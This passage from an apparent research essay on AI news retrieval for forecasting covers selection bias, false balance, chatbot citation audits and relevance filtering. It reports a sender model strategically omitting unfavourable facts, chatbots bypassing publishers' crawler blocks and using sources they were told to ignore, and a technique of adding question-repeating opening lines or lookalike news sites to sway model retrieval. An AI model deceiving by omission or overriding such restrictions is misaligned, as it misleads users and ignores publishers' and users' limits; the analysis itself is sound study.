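A prompt with fifteen summaries contains no trace of the articles that the system discarded, so a model has even fewer reminders of them than Enke's participants had. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) is the nearest test. One language model knew the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and tried to make a favourable impression on another model, which had to estimate all the facts. In one pairing, the researchers let the receiving model see the true value of anything the sender disclosed, and the sender largely stopped inventing things and began leaving out unfavourable facts instead.

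Mahmud and colleagues also measured how far receivers' guesses about omitted facts fell below the average they should have expected beforehand. In games with 12 facts, all five models guessed slightly below that average. In games with 24, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini barely lowered their guesses, although senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. This may not be entirely an error, since senders paid for every claim and might have omitted a fact to save money. Still, the result suggests that models can't be relied on to treat omissions as suspicious.

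Models also make the opposite mistake. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a problem with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model had to estimate that reliability itself.

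If the red urn is 60% red and the blue urn is 40% red, a red chip shown to the model multiplies the odds on the red urn by 1.5. A report of a red chip from someone who is right 80% of the time multiplies them by only 1.27, because the probability of that report is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for the red urn and 0.44 for the blue one. If the model sets the reliability at one half, the multiplier is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds. Models often chose exactly one half, at rates that depended on how the reporter was described. In one configuration, they did so for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white.

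A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often models discarded them. Adding a vague warning such as "beware of media bias" to a prompt may therefore lead the model to throw evidence away instead of correcting it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns people against the same habit of ignoring unwelcome arguments because someone filtered them. Scoring the models over twelve rounds and revealing after each whether the report had been true did help. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Feedback did not help Enke's participants, but they had a quite different task. They had to notice that something was missing, while Arnold and colleagues' models learned the reliability of one reporter from a growing record.

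A model may also know the right correction and fail to apply it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record, and then swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source at least 99% of the time, but the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. Adding an explicit principle for weighing the evidence raised the influence of the records by 39 and 47 percentage points in two of the Qwen models, but not in a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues did not label any choice in the unresolved cases as correct, so their figures measure how much a model uses a source's record, but not how much it should.

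### Equal space for each side

If the judge can't correct for selection, competition between sources might. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed when this works, for parties who want to influence a decision and can supply only verifiable information. A sophisticated judge who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. For example, if sellers can prove their car's condition on a scale from one to ten, the owner of a ten will do so, and a buyer can infer that a silent seller has at most a nine. The owner of a nine then has reason to prove that, and so on until only the owner of a one stays silent.

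A retrieval system rarely knows what an outlet wants or could have reported, so it can't draw such conclusions from what the outlet leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when a judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is not generally enough, but it can help a great deal if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Courtrooms rely on this opposition, which gives prosecution and defence between them a motive to present every relevant fact. Yudkowsky considers two such advocates almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers.

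An editor or a system can give each side equal space in a set of documents without deciding who is right, which is useful if they lack the expertise to decide. Anyone can check the balance by counting. Equal space also suits disputes about what a city or country should do, where the answer depends partly on what people value.

Giving both sides equal space removes information a judge needs when one side has more evidence. Suppose the complete record of the merger talks contains twenty equally informative developments, fourteen of them favourable. Someone who read all twenty should raise their estimate from 10% to 74%. Someone who read six from each side would stay at 10%, whatever the other eight were. Equal numbers give the right answer for the eight reports in the worked example only because the correct calculation there also returns the starting probability.

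False balance means giving a weakly supported position about as much room as a strongly supported one. The standard example comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which sampled 636 news articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural variation explains all of it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% mentioned only the human contribution, and another 6% stressed doubts about it.

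These figures are old, but people still cite them as if they described current coverage. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded articles from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Of the 2,662 that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, under 6%, were falsely balanced. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, since the later one includes opinion pieces and more countries, but differences in coding alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

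It is less certain that false balance misled readers. The blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objects that surveys repeatedly found that the American public accepted the scientific consensus throughout the period. This is another reason to measure judgments directly instead of inferring them from the documents, though it does not excuse the coverage.

### Space in proportion to expert opinion or evidence

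Giving views proportional space is the natural answer to false balance. It also helps a judge who ignores how the evidence was selected. Someone who simply averages the visible evidence, as many of Enke's participants did, will be about right if that evidence resembles the whole. The judge therefore has much less to correct for than with filtered evidence.

But someone has to set the proportions. Boykoff and Boykoff define bias as the distance between newspaper coverage and the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They add in a footnote that "no absolute standard of non-distortion exists." Their choice of standard is easy to defend on the question of whether humans are warming the planet. McAllister and colleagues cite research finding that 97% of relevant experts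 agree that they are, and several independent institutions had reached the same conclusion.

Boykoff and Boykoff also applied the method to coverage of what governments should do about warming, 78% of which was balanced, according to ScienceBlog. They judged this coverage against a general agreement among scientists that action should be immediate and mandatory. *boykoff revisited* (2008), a later post on the same blog as the earlier criticism, rightly argues that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. Climate scientists can estimate the damage from delay, but whether to prevent it by law or by voluntary measures also depends on costs, fairness and political judgment. A system that used the same standard would treat one policy position as neutral and describe departures from it as distortion.

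Expert opinion and evidence can also call for different proportions. When 97 of 100 experts agree, the probability that they are right may be much higher than 97% if they worked independently, or lower if they all relied on one faulty dataset. For most questions that a forecasting system receives, no one has counted how many experts hold each view. The system might then set the proportions from its own first estimate. That would be worse than having no rule, because the system would retrieve mostly what agreed with its estimate, much as Enke's computer did with the participants' guesses, and then treat the result as confirmation.

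Judging in proportion to the evidence has a similar gap, because the result depends on which evidence the system counts. In the merger example, six favourable reports out of eight might match the proportion in all published coverage, but that coverage would still misrepresent the talks.

### The user's own choice of sources

Letting users choose their sources avoids giving a developer the power to decide what counts as balanced. Users also know more about their purpose than the system does. A lawyer preparing for trial may want only the other side's best evidence, and a company may want answers only from its own files. If a user asks what a particular newspaper has reported about a merger, searching other newspapers would be a mistake.

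This settles what the user wants to read, but it doesn't make a forecast based on those sources accurate. Enke's experiment partly tests news feeds fitted to the user, since the computer favoured numbers that agreed with each person's first guess. Participants in that condition could expect to earn €6.33 for accuracy, against €10.32 in the control group, although both groups' information was equally valuable. They hadn't chosen the selection rule, so the loss came from failing to correct for it. Users who pick their own sources may find it easier to remember what those sources exclude than users whose feeds the system fitted to their past clicks. One reasonable compromise is for a forecasting system to give the forecast from the user's sources alongside one from a wider search, and let the user interpret any difference.

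When a user chooses to exclude a source, removing its documents before the model sees them is safer than telling the model to ignore them. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, found that models explicitly told to ignore an unreliable source often recognised it as untrustworthy but used it in their answers anyway. Reasoning models did better, but all had trouble.

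## Choosing queries and sources

When a chatbot with web search gets a news question wrong, it has usually found nothing useful or read the wrong page, rather than misread the right one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, generated each day from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots answered 88% correctly on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the search had found nothing relevant enough; in 33%, the chatbot had answered from a source on the same subject that gave different details; and in only 3%, it had misread the right source.

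The scores are higher than an ordinary user should expect, because picking one of five answers is easier than writing one. On one day, the researchers asked the questions both ways, and accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them. The causes assigned to the errors are also approximate. All three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, and a badly worded query could count as a search failure even though the chatbot wrote it. But a simpler test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers switched off web search, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

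An answer can be marked wrong in this test without being false. A BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10–12%, and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues marked this wrong because it didn't match the article behind the question, which is fair for a news quiz. But someone making a forecast would want to know that both figures had been published, and an answer based on either page alone would leave one out.

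### What the index contains

Publishers decide much of what an AI search can read. Programs called crawlers collect pages for a search index, and a website can use a robots.txt file to list which pages each crawler may copy. Many news publishers use this file to refuse AI companies. Compliance is voluntary, but publishers can add technical blocks, threaten to sue or sell access instead.

Every question in the Stanford audit came from a BBC article, but the chatbots differed in how often they cited the BBC. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, and the other three almost never. The BBC enforces its restrictions and has threatened legal action against AI companies, so the researchers think the gap reflects licences and compliance as much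 as search quality, and Grok's high rate may only mean that its crawler is less strict about permission.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but still answered 90% of the questions correctly. So when a publisher blocks a chatbot from its report on a widely covered event, the main effect is that the chatbot uses someone else's version. *Chatbots Churn News but How Accurate Are They* describes an earlier study by Columbia University's Tow Center, from March 2025, in which chatbots often cited syndicated copies of articles instead of the originals and sometimes bypassed publishers' blocks.

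The loss is greater for a story that only one outlet has, such as a local paper's investigation of a councillor. If that outlet blocks the crawler, the model can't learn from the search results that the investigation exists. A paywall can limit the system to the headline and opening paragraph. Headlines alone shifted the severity ratings in Zhou and Zhang's experiment, so a system should record when it has read only part of an article.

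*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research that found reputable news sites more likely than sites carrying misinformation to block AI crawlers. This imbalance makes the blocks more harmful than they would be if both kinds of site used them equally. Someone with a couple of newspaper subscriptions may therefore start with better material than an AI search does, however well the search ranks what it has.

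Search also works worse in some languages. Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and 89 to 91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The chatbots read and wrote Hindi competently, but when the search missed the local article, they often answered from English pages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The test probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English results, and because BBC Hindi runs more of the local stories that chatbots find hard in any language.

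### How the query narrows the search

A system can find only what is in its index, and the query determines which small part of the index it retrieves. The fullest record of what models search for comes from Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races. They recorded the searches and citations behind more than 15,750 answers, about five a day from each model for each race.

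Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. The question didn't specify any of these subjects, so each model chose what to search for. Claude's searches neglected the candidates' plans compared with a nonprofit's voter guide, but were fairly typical of newspapers, which critics have long accused of covering elections as horse races.

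The user's wording matters too. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) assembled about 17,000 news articles, split evenly between left and right. A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. The queries in each pair covered the same aspect of the same story, but one suggested a left-leaning asker and the other a right-leaning one. For example, one query asked whether a proposed minimum wage of $10.10 was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other asked whether it would spread job losses unfairly.

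With all six search methods tested (five embedding searches and BM25), the left-leaning queries retrieved a more left-leaning set of articles than the right-leaning queries did. Real questions from two political forums on Reddit gave the same result. Part of this gap is ordinary relevance, since a question about job losses should find articles about job losses. However, differences in vocabulary between the queries explained little of it.

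The result of the researchers' other test is easier to call a fault, because the right document did not depend on who was asking. They rewrote 4,999 patients' questions with features of African American Language, keeping the content the same, and checked how high each method ranked the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. Every method ranked it lower, on average, for the rewritten questions. Both tests measured only the search results, so they don't show how much of the difference would carry over into a model's answer.

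A query can also contain a mistake. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of questions. One question asked for a percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation" when the BBC had attributed the figure to a different organisation. The four chatbots' accuracy had been between 88% and 96%. With the altered questions, it fell to 70% for Grok 4, 19% for GPT-5 and somewhere in between for the other two, even though they could choose "insufficient information" as an answer. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

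Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the models took the user's facts as given and searched for material that fitted them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so noticing an error did not guarantee a good answer. The researchers deliberately made the alterations subtle. A well-informed person might also miss a wrong attribution, but the study had no human comparison group.

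### How ranking and the choice of pages narrow it further

After a search, the model gets a ranked list, reads some of the pages and cites fewer still. Minici and colleagues' week-long comparison with Google News, based on requests for ten articles at a time, shows roughly how few outlets remain. The Gini index in the table below measures how concentrated the links are. It is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of links and approaches 1 if a single outlet gets nearly all of them.

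| System | Articles returned | Distinct outlets | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 127 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 0.65 |

Claude and Gemini returned fewer articles than Google News, which partly explains why they drew on fewer outlets. GPT-4o-mini returned almost as many articles as Google News, but from fewer than half as many outlets. Claude spread its links across outlets about as evenly as Google News did, so Minici and colleagues' general conclusion that AI assistants spread their links less evenly doesn't hold for Claude.

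Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that news citations were concentrated among a few outlets in real use as well. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations that people had with 12 models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Reuters received 23% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, the Associated Press (AP) received 12%, and the top twenty outlets together received 67%. The top twenty received 32% for Google's models and 29% for models from Perplexity, an AI search company.

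When a model relies heavily on two news agencies, a story they ignore has fewer other ways to reach it. This reliance is not obviously bad, though. Newspapers have long done the same, and someone who read Reuters every day would be better informed than most people.

Models from different companies also use different sources. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit, most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site, and over half of its citations were to news. Among news outlets, GPT used AP most, Claude used Yahoo, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the New York Times. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

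Models can read the same facts even when their sources overlap little. Yahoo republishes other outlets' stories, so an AP report that Claude read on Yahoo and GPT read on AP's own site would count as two sources. Repeated runs of one model can also find different pages, so any difference between companies has to be judged against that variation. Still, the contrast between campaign websites and news reports is too large for republishing to explain. A candidate's site presents the candidate's own case, while a news report usually includes some response from the other side.

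Whether AI search leans to the left depends on the baseline. Yang scored outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links more on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of news citations, depending on the AI company, and right-leaning ones received between 0.3% and 1.2%. Almost all the rest went to a broad centre category that included the New York Times and CNN.

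Minici and colleagues found that, compared with Google News, GPT-4o-mini favoured more right-leaning outlets, Claude favoured slightly more right-leaning ones, and only Gemini tilted modestly to the left. The two studies used different models and outlet ratings, but their findings need not conflict. Earlier audits had found that Google favours left-leaning outlets, so a system can cite hardly any right-leaning outlets and still be to the right of Google News. Google News is not a neutral baseline, but a baseline of equal citations for left and right would have the same problems as the equal-space standard.

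Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar pattern in chatbots asked to check political claims. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources they cited as generally credible, but the mix leaned left, even with PolitiFact, the fact-checking site they cited most, excluded. The study does not establish whether the cause was the models, their search or the supply of articles on the web.

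Developers can't rely on users to notice poor sources. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which someone chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets predicted the choice, but people tended to choose the longer answer. A company that tunes its system to such votes will therefore get longer answers, with almost no guidance on which sources to use.

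### Sites made for chatbots to find

Some publishers now write for AI search. Campaigns are putting out more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is ordinary publicity, much like sending a press release to a newspaper, but other groups disguise who is behind their material.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results of an audit published in September 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan lookalike, and only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. ChatGPT had the highest citation rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. Each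 chatbot gave 24 answers, so the four-point difference between Copilot and Claude amounts to a single answer.

NewsGuard chose prompts connected with these sites, so the 48.2% does not estimate how often election answers in general cite them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and it has launched its own chatbot, which answers only from sources it rates as reliable. That doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit with prompts taken from real voters.

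Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period. That difference could produce the gap even if the models had no political preference, because a search is more likely to match pages from a network that publishes more of them.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes how NPR, the American public radio network, found another set of lookalikes in October. NPR put 37 questions about candidates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine. ChatGPT cited the lookalikes in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited them, though it declined to answer seven questions, and none of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results. NPR asked each question only once, but when it later repeated one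 five times, ChatGPT cited the same lookalike every time.

That lookalike, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 articles, all about one Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and said he had the most detailed published plan, which may have been true. A local resident who opened the Beacon would soon notice that it covered only one person, but nobody could tell that from a single citation. The network's sites allow a long list of AI crawlers that many newspapers block, and each site has a plain-text list of its articles, in a format meant for language models. NPR could not find out who runs the network.

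Gemini's and Google's results show that a search of the same web at the same time could avoid returning these sites. They don't show that Google's ranking is immune to them, since one had reached Google's first page earlier in October, before the company acted against it.

A site can have this effect without posing as a newspaper. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls and designed to influence chatbots. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on nonprofits' voter guides in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, so an audit of a chatbot's sources can soon be out of date.

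AI-written pages are also common among cited sources more generally. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages the chatbots cited through a program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged about 16% of them. Such programs make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. For comparison, Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. The two samples are too different to compare exactly, but AI-written pages are less overrepresented among cited sources than they appear from the 16% alone.

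### Compared with a search engine, or with a person

People who give up chatbots will mostly go back to search engines, which have faults of their own. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one question of the second kind was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They tried the 30 questions on six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

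The chatbots corrected the false story roughly three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the search engines' links to leave it entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the story more than half the time.

The scoring was generous to the search engines. A page of results passed if it had even one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. But the search engines included Russia's Yandex, so the chatbots' advantage over Google alone may be smaller. NewsGuard supplied the stories and fact-checks, but its business would have gained more from a worse result for the chatbots.

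This is much better than GPT-5's 19% on altered questions, most likely because fact-checkers had already written about the false stories NPR used, and a search could find their corrections. Suzgun and colleagues had just made up their altered details, so nobody had published corrections of them. NPR also describes a working paper, by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A House race with little local reporting fits that description, so success against well-known propaganda is weak evidence of how well the tools would handle such a race.

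An audit's results are hard to interpret without a comparison. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* says that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections has a 90% chance of a material flaw, based on an evaluation of 3,136 prompts on four chatbots. These flaws include factual errors, partisan lean, and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the flawed answers had only the other kinds of flaw.

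Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* adds that about 15% of all answers in that evaluation cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, rising to 35% on foreign policy. In NPR's test, however, AI answers cited state-linked outlets at rates largely similar to those in ordinary search results, so the problem may come more from the web and its search engines than from the chatbots. For some questions, such as what the Chinese government has announced, state media is an appropriate source.

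A search engine is the right comparison for a chatbot when a member of the public has a passing question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with an ordinary search would be delighted. A company that replaces an analyst with a forecasting system needs the harder standard of a good analyst, who knows which local paper covers a district, subscribes to it and would call someone if the paper had nothing. None of these audits compared a chatbot with such an analyst.

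### Searching more widely and keeping a record

The easiest improvement is to search with several wordings. For the merger in the earlier example, a system could run separate searches using the companies' own phrase for the deal, the terms its critics use, and technical terms from competition law. Each will match articles that the others miss. The system should also check any premise in the user's question with a separate neutral query. If someone asks why the regulator rejected the merger, the system should first check whether the regulator did reject it.

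At least one query should look for the opposite answer. If the question is whether a merger will close, that query can name events that would stop it, such as a lawsuit, a rival bid or a shareholder revolt. This works better than adding "not" to the query, because an embedding search tends to treat "the merger will close" and "the merger will not close" as nearly the same text. Since the system went looking for both sides, the number of articles it finds for each is weak evidence of which outcome is more likely. The more useful evidence is the facts in the articles, and whether a determined search for obstacles finds any.

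Primary documents avoid some of the selection that happens when journalists turn an event into an article. For a merger, these are company filings and court records, and for an election, the state's own website. AI systems often omit them. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its answers to voters' questions, and Google's AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of the links. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, mostly because of Arizona's large and changing field. An official list of candidates would be the obvious place to check. Primary documents have their own slant. A company's filing is the company's account, so it should supplement news reports rather than replace them.

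Searching in other languages can find facts that English sources lack. Caulfield told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only published correction was in Turkish. A chatbot found the correction and summarised it. For local events, the system should search in the local language and, where possible, from a server in that country. But changing the language also changes which sources the system finds. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered more positively about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom. A system that searches in two languages should therefore record the language of each claim's source, so that it can detect conflicts between sources in different languages.

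The system should log what it read as well as what it cited. Citations don't fully show what shaped an answer, and NPR mentions research that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. The log should include every query, the full list of results in order, the pages the system opened, whether it got the whole text, and the pages it cited. It should store each page's address, not just the outlet's name. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* describes an AI-written note on a betting site that credited a report to the Financial Times but linked to a site in a pro-Russian network.

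With such a log, a developer can find out where a bad source got in. Suppose an answer about a House race cites a lookalike and ignores the local newspaper. If the newspaper was in the results and the model didn't open it, the model chose badly. If the model tried to open it and got only a paywall notice, a subscription may fix the problem. If the newspaper never appeared in the results, the developer can search for its article by exact title. If that search finds the article, the problem is probably the query or the ranking. Otherwise, the index probably doesn't have it.

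## Filtering articles for relevance

A relevance filter drops articles that score low on closeness to the question. Halawi and colleagues used one to keep irrelevant articles from misleading the model. But such a filter can keep an article that is close to the question yet has almost no information about the answer, and drop one that seems off the subject but could change the forecast a great deal.

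### How the 2024 filter worked

Halawi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap model at the time, rate each article's relevance to the question from 1 ("irrelevant") to 6 ("most relevant"), based on the article's title and first 250 words. In the prompt, they instructed the model to give a 1 to any page that showed only a paywall notice or an error message, but they did not define relevance beyond the labels on the scale. They did not try to find the best cut-off or prompt wording.

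Reading only the opening of each article saved about 70% of the cost. To check the filter's accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the full text of 169 articles retrieved for 15 questions. The filter kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 rated relevant, and 65% of the articles it kept were relevant by GPT-4's ratings. When the researchers compared embeddings instead, with a cut-off that also kept 73% of the relevant articles, 54% of the articles kept were relevant.

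The lost quarter of articles is probably not a random sample. News writers tend to put the newest facts first and the background last, so an article that is useful for its history of similar cases may look irrelevant from its first 250 words.

This check compared one relevance rating with another, so it doesn't show whether the filter improved the forecasts. The researchers had also used the same kind of rating in earlier steps. They chose their two query prompts because the articles those prompts found had the highest average ratings, 3.08 and 3.09, against less than 3.04 for the other prompts. They chose the two news services by adding up the ratings of all the articles each one returned, which favours a service that returns more. If the ratings are too low for some kind of article, all of these choices will tend to exclude it, and checking relevance again will not reveal the problem.

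In one test on past questions, checked against actual outcomes, the system forecast more accurately when it ordered the summaries by relevance than when it put the most recent first. This supports using relevance to rank the articles that remain after filtering, but the test did not cover the articles the filter had already dropped.

### Closeness to the question and value as evidence

A report is evidence for an outcome if it is more likely to appear when that outcome is coming than when it isn't. In the merger example, a favourable report multiplied the odds by 1.227 and an unfavourable one by 0.545. Suppose a columnist writes a piece called "Will the merger go through?" It names both companies and discusses the exact question, so it would probably get a 6. But columnists speculate about doomed deals as readily as about sound ones, so the column's appearance multiplies the odds by about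 1. The column may mention useful facts, but other articles have usually reported them already.

A table showing how often mergers of this kind succeed would probably score much lower, because it names neither company. Yet in the example it matters more than all eight news reports together, which, read correctly, multiplied the odds by only 1.017. A system that started from 50% without the table would stay at about 50% after reading the reports, while a system with the table would be at 10%. Over many such questions, the first system would average a Brier score of about 0.25 and the second about 0.09. Halawi and colleagues' best prompt included an instruction to consider how often such events happen, but if the filter has dropped the table, the model has to rely on its memory for that rate.

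The absence of news can also be strong evidence, but the filter usually has no article to score in that case. Suppose the question is whether a company will announce a takeover by Friday, and the starting probability is 30%. The press has a 60% chance of reporting the takeover by Wednesday if it is coming, and a 10% chance of reporting a false rumour if it isn't. Finding no report by Wednesday multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, which lowers the probability to 16%.

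A system can use this evidence only if it gives the judging model a record of what it searched for, where and when, and the empty result. The search must also have been able to find the report. An empty result is very weak evidence if the index doesn't include the financial press.

Journalists do sometimes report that nothing has happened. Halawi and colleagues asked their system whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system retrieved articles reporting that he had made no official announcement. The human crowd's forecast had dropped to 1%, but the system answered 20%. The researchers suspect safety training had made the model hedge. The filter had passed the right articles, so a better filter would not have helped.

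### Relevance can count twice

The judging model may also give more weight to text that closely matches the question. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting Yes and one supporting No, told it to use only that text, and recorded which answer it chose. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and measured its win rate as the share of trials in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported.

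In four of the five models, all but GPT-4, paragraphs with embeddings closer to the question won more often. The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared the effects with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help, and sometimes hurt. Adding an opening line that repeated the question and said the text was about it raised the win rate substantially.

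Some of this preference may be reasonable. Another successful edit added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, and a clear answer can be more useful than a vague one. But the opening line added neither evidence nor clarity. A website owner could add such a line to every page, which might help the pages pass the filter and then persuade the model.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little connection with the win rates, so a filter prompted to judge how convincing articles are, instead of how relevant they are, might not have predicted which ones would influence the answer.

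These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that stronger evidence generally made models more confident. More credible sources improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers did not reflect the difference. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment, two current models treated source records in opposite ways. Developers can't assume they know whether a current model shares the weakness found in 2024, but they can repeat the opening-line test on it with little effort.

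### Ranking for variety

A filter that scores articles one at a time can fill all fifteen places with versions of the same agency report. Diversified ranking avoids this by comparing each candidate with the articles already chosen. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998. It first takes the most relevant article, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

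λ × relevance to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar article already chosen

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and lower values favour variety. Suppose the first pick reports that a regulator has asked the merging companies for more documents, and λ is 0.7:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first pick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another report of the regulator's request | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.616 − 0.285 = 0.331 |
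| Report on the buyer's debts | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.560 − 0.090 = 0.470 |

The article about debts wins although it is less relevant. The near-duplicate would win only if λ were above about 0.89.

Choosing articles on varied subjects doesn't ensure varied viewpoints. Two articles that disagree about whether the regulator will approve the merger use much the same words, so their embeddings may be very similar. The formula could then drop one as a near-duplicate, yet treat three optimistic articles about the regulator, the financing and the shareholders as varied. *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine* (2021) distinguishes between these two aims. Varied subjects can help with an ambiguous query, such as "jaguar", which could mean the animal or the car. Finding different viewpoints requires the system to identify and compare the documents' arguments.

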